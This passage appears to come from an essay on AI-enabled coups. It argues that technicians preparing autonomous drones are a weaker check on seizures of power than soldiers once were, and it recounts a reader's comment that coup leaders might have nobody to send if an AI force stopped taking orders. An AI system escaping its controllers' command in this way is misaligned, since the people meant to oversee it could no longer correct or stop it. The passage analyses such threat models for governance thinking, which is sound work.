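Until robots can do their own maintenance, technicians could still refuse to prepare the drones. But a technician has less reason to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd. She may believe the drones are going to the border, or never hear where they went. If the drones are already in automatic launchers, her refusal comes too late to stop the first attack. By contrast, the Petrograd garrison could end the tsar's power overnight because its soldiers were the force he relied on to control the streets.

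A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an article about small groups that might use AI to seize power, points out that the leaders of such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out and could not easily use people to control it. Loyal soldiers could at least guard the server room, but leaders who had built a force that did not need soldiers might have nobody to send if it stopped taking orders.
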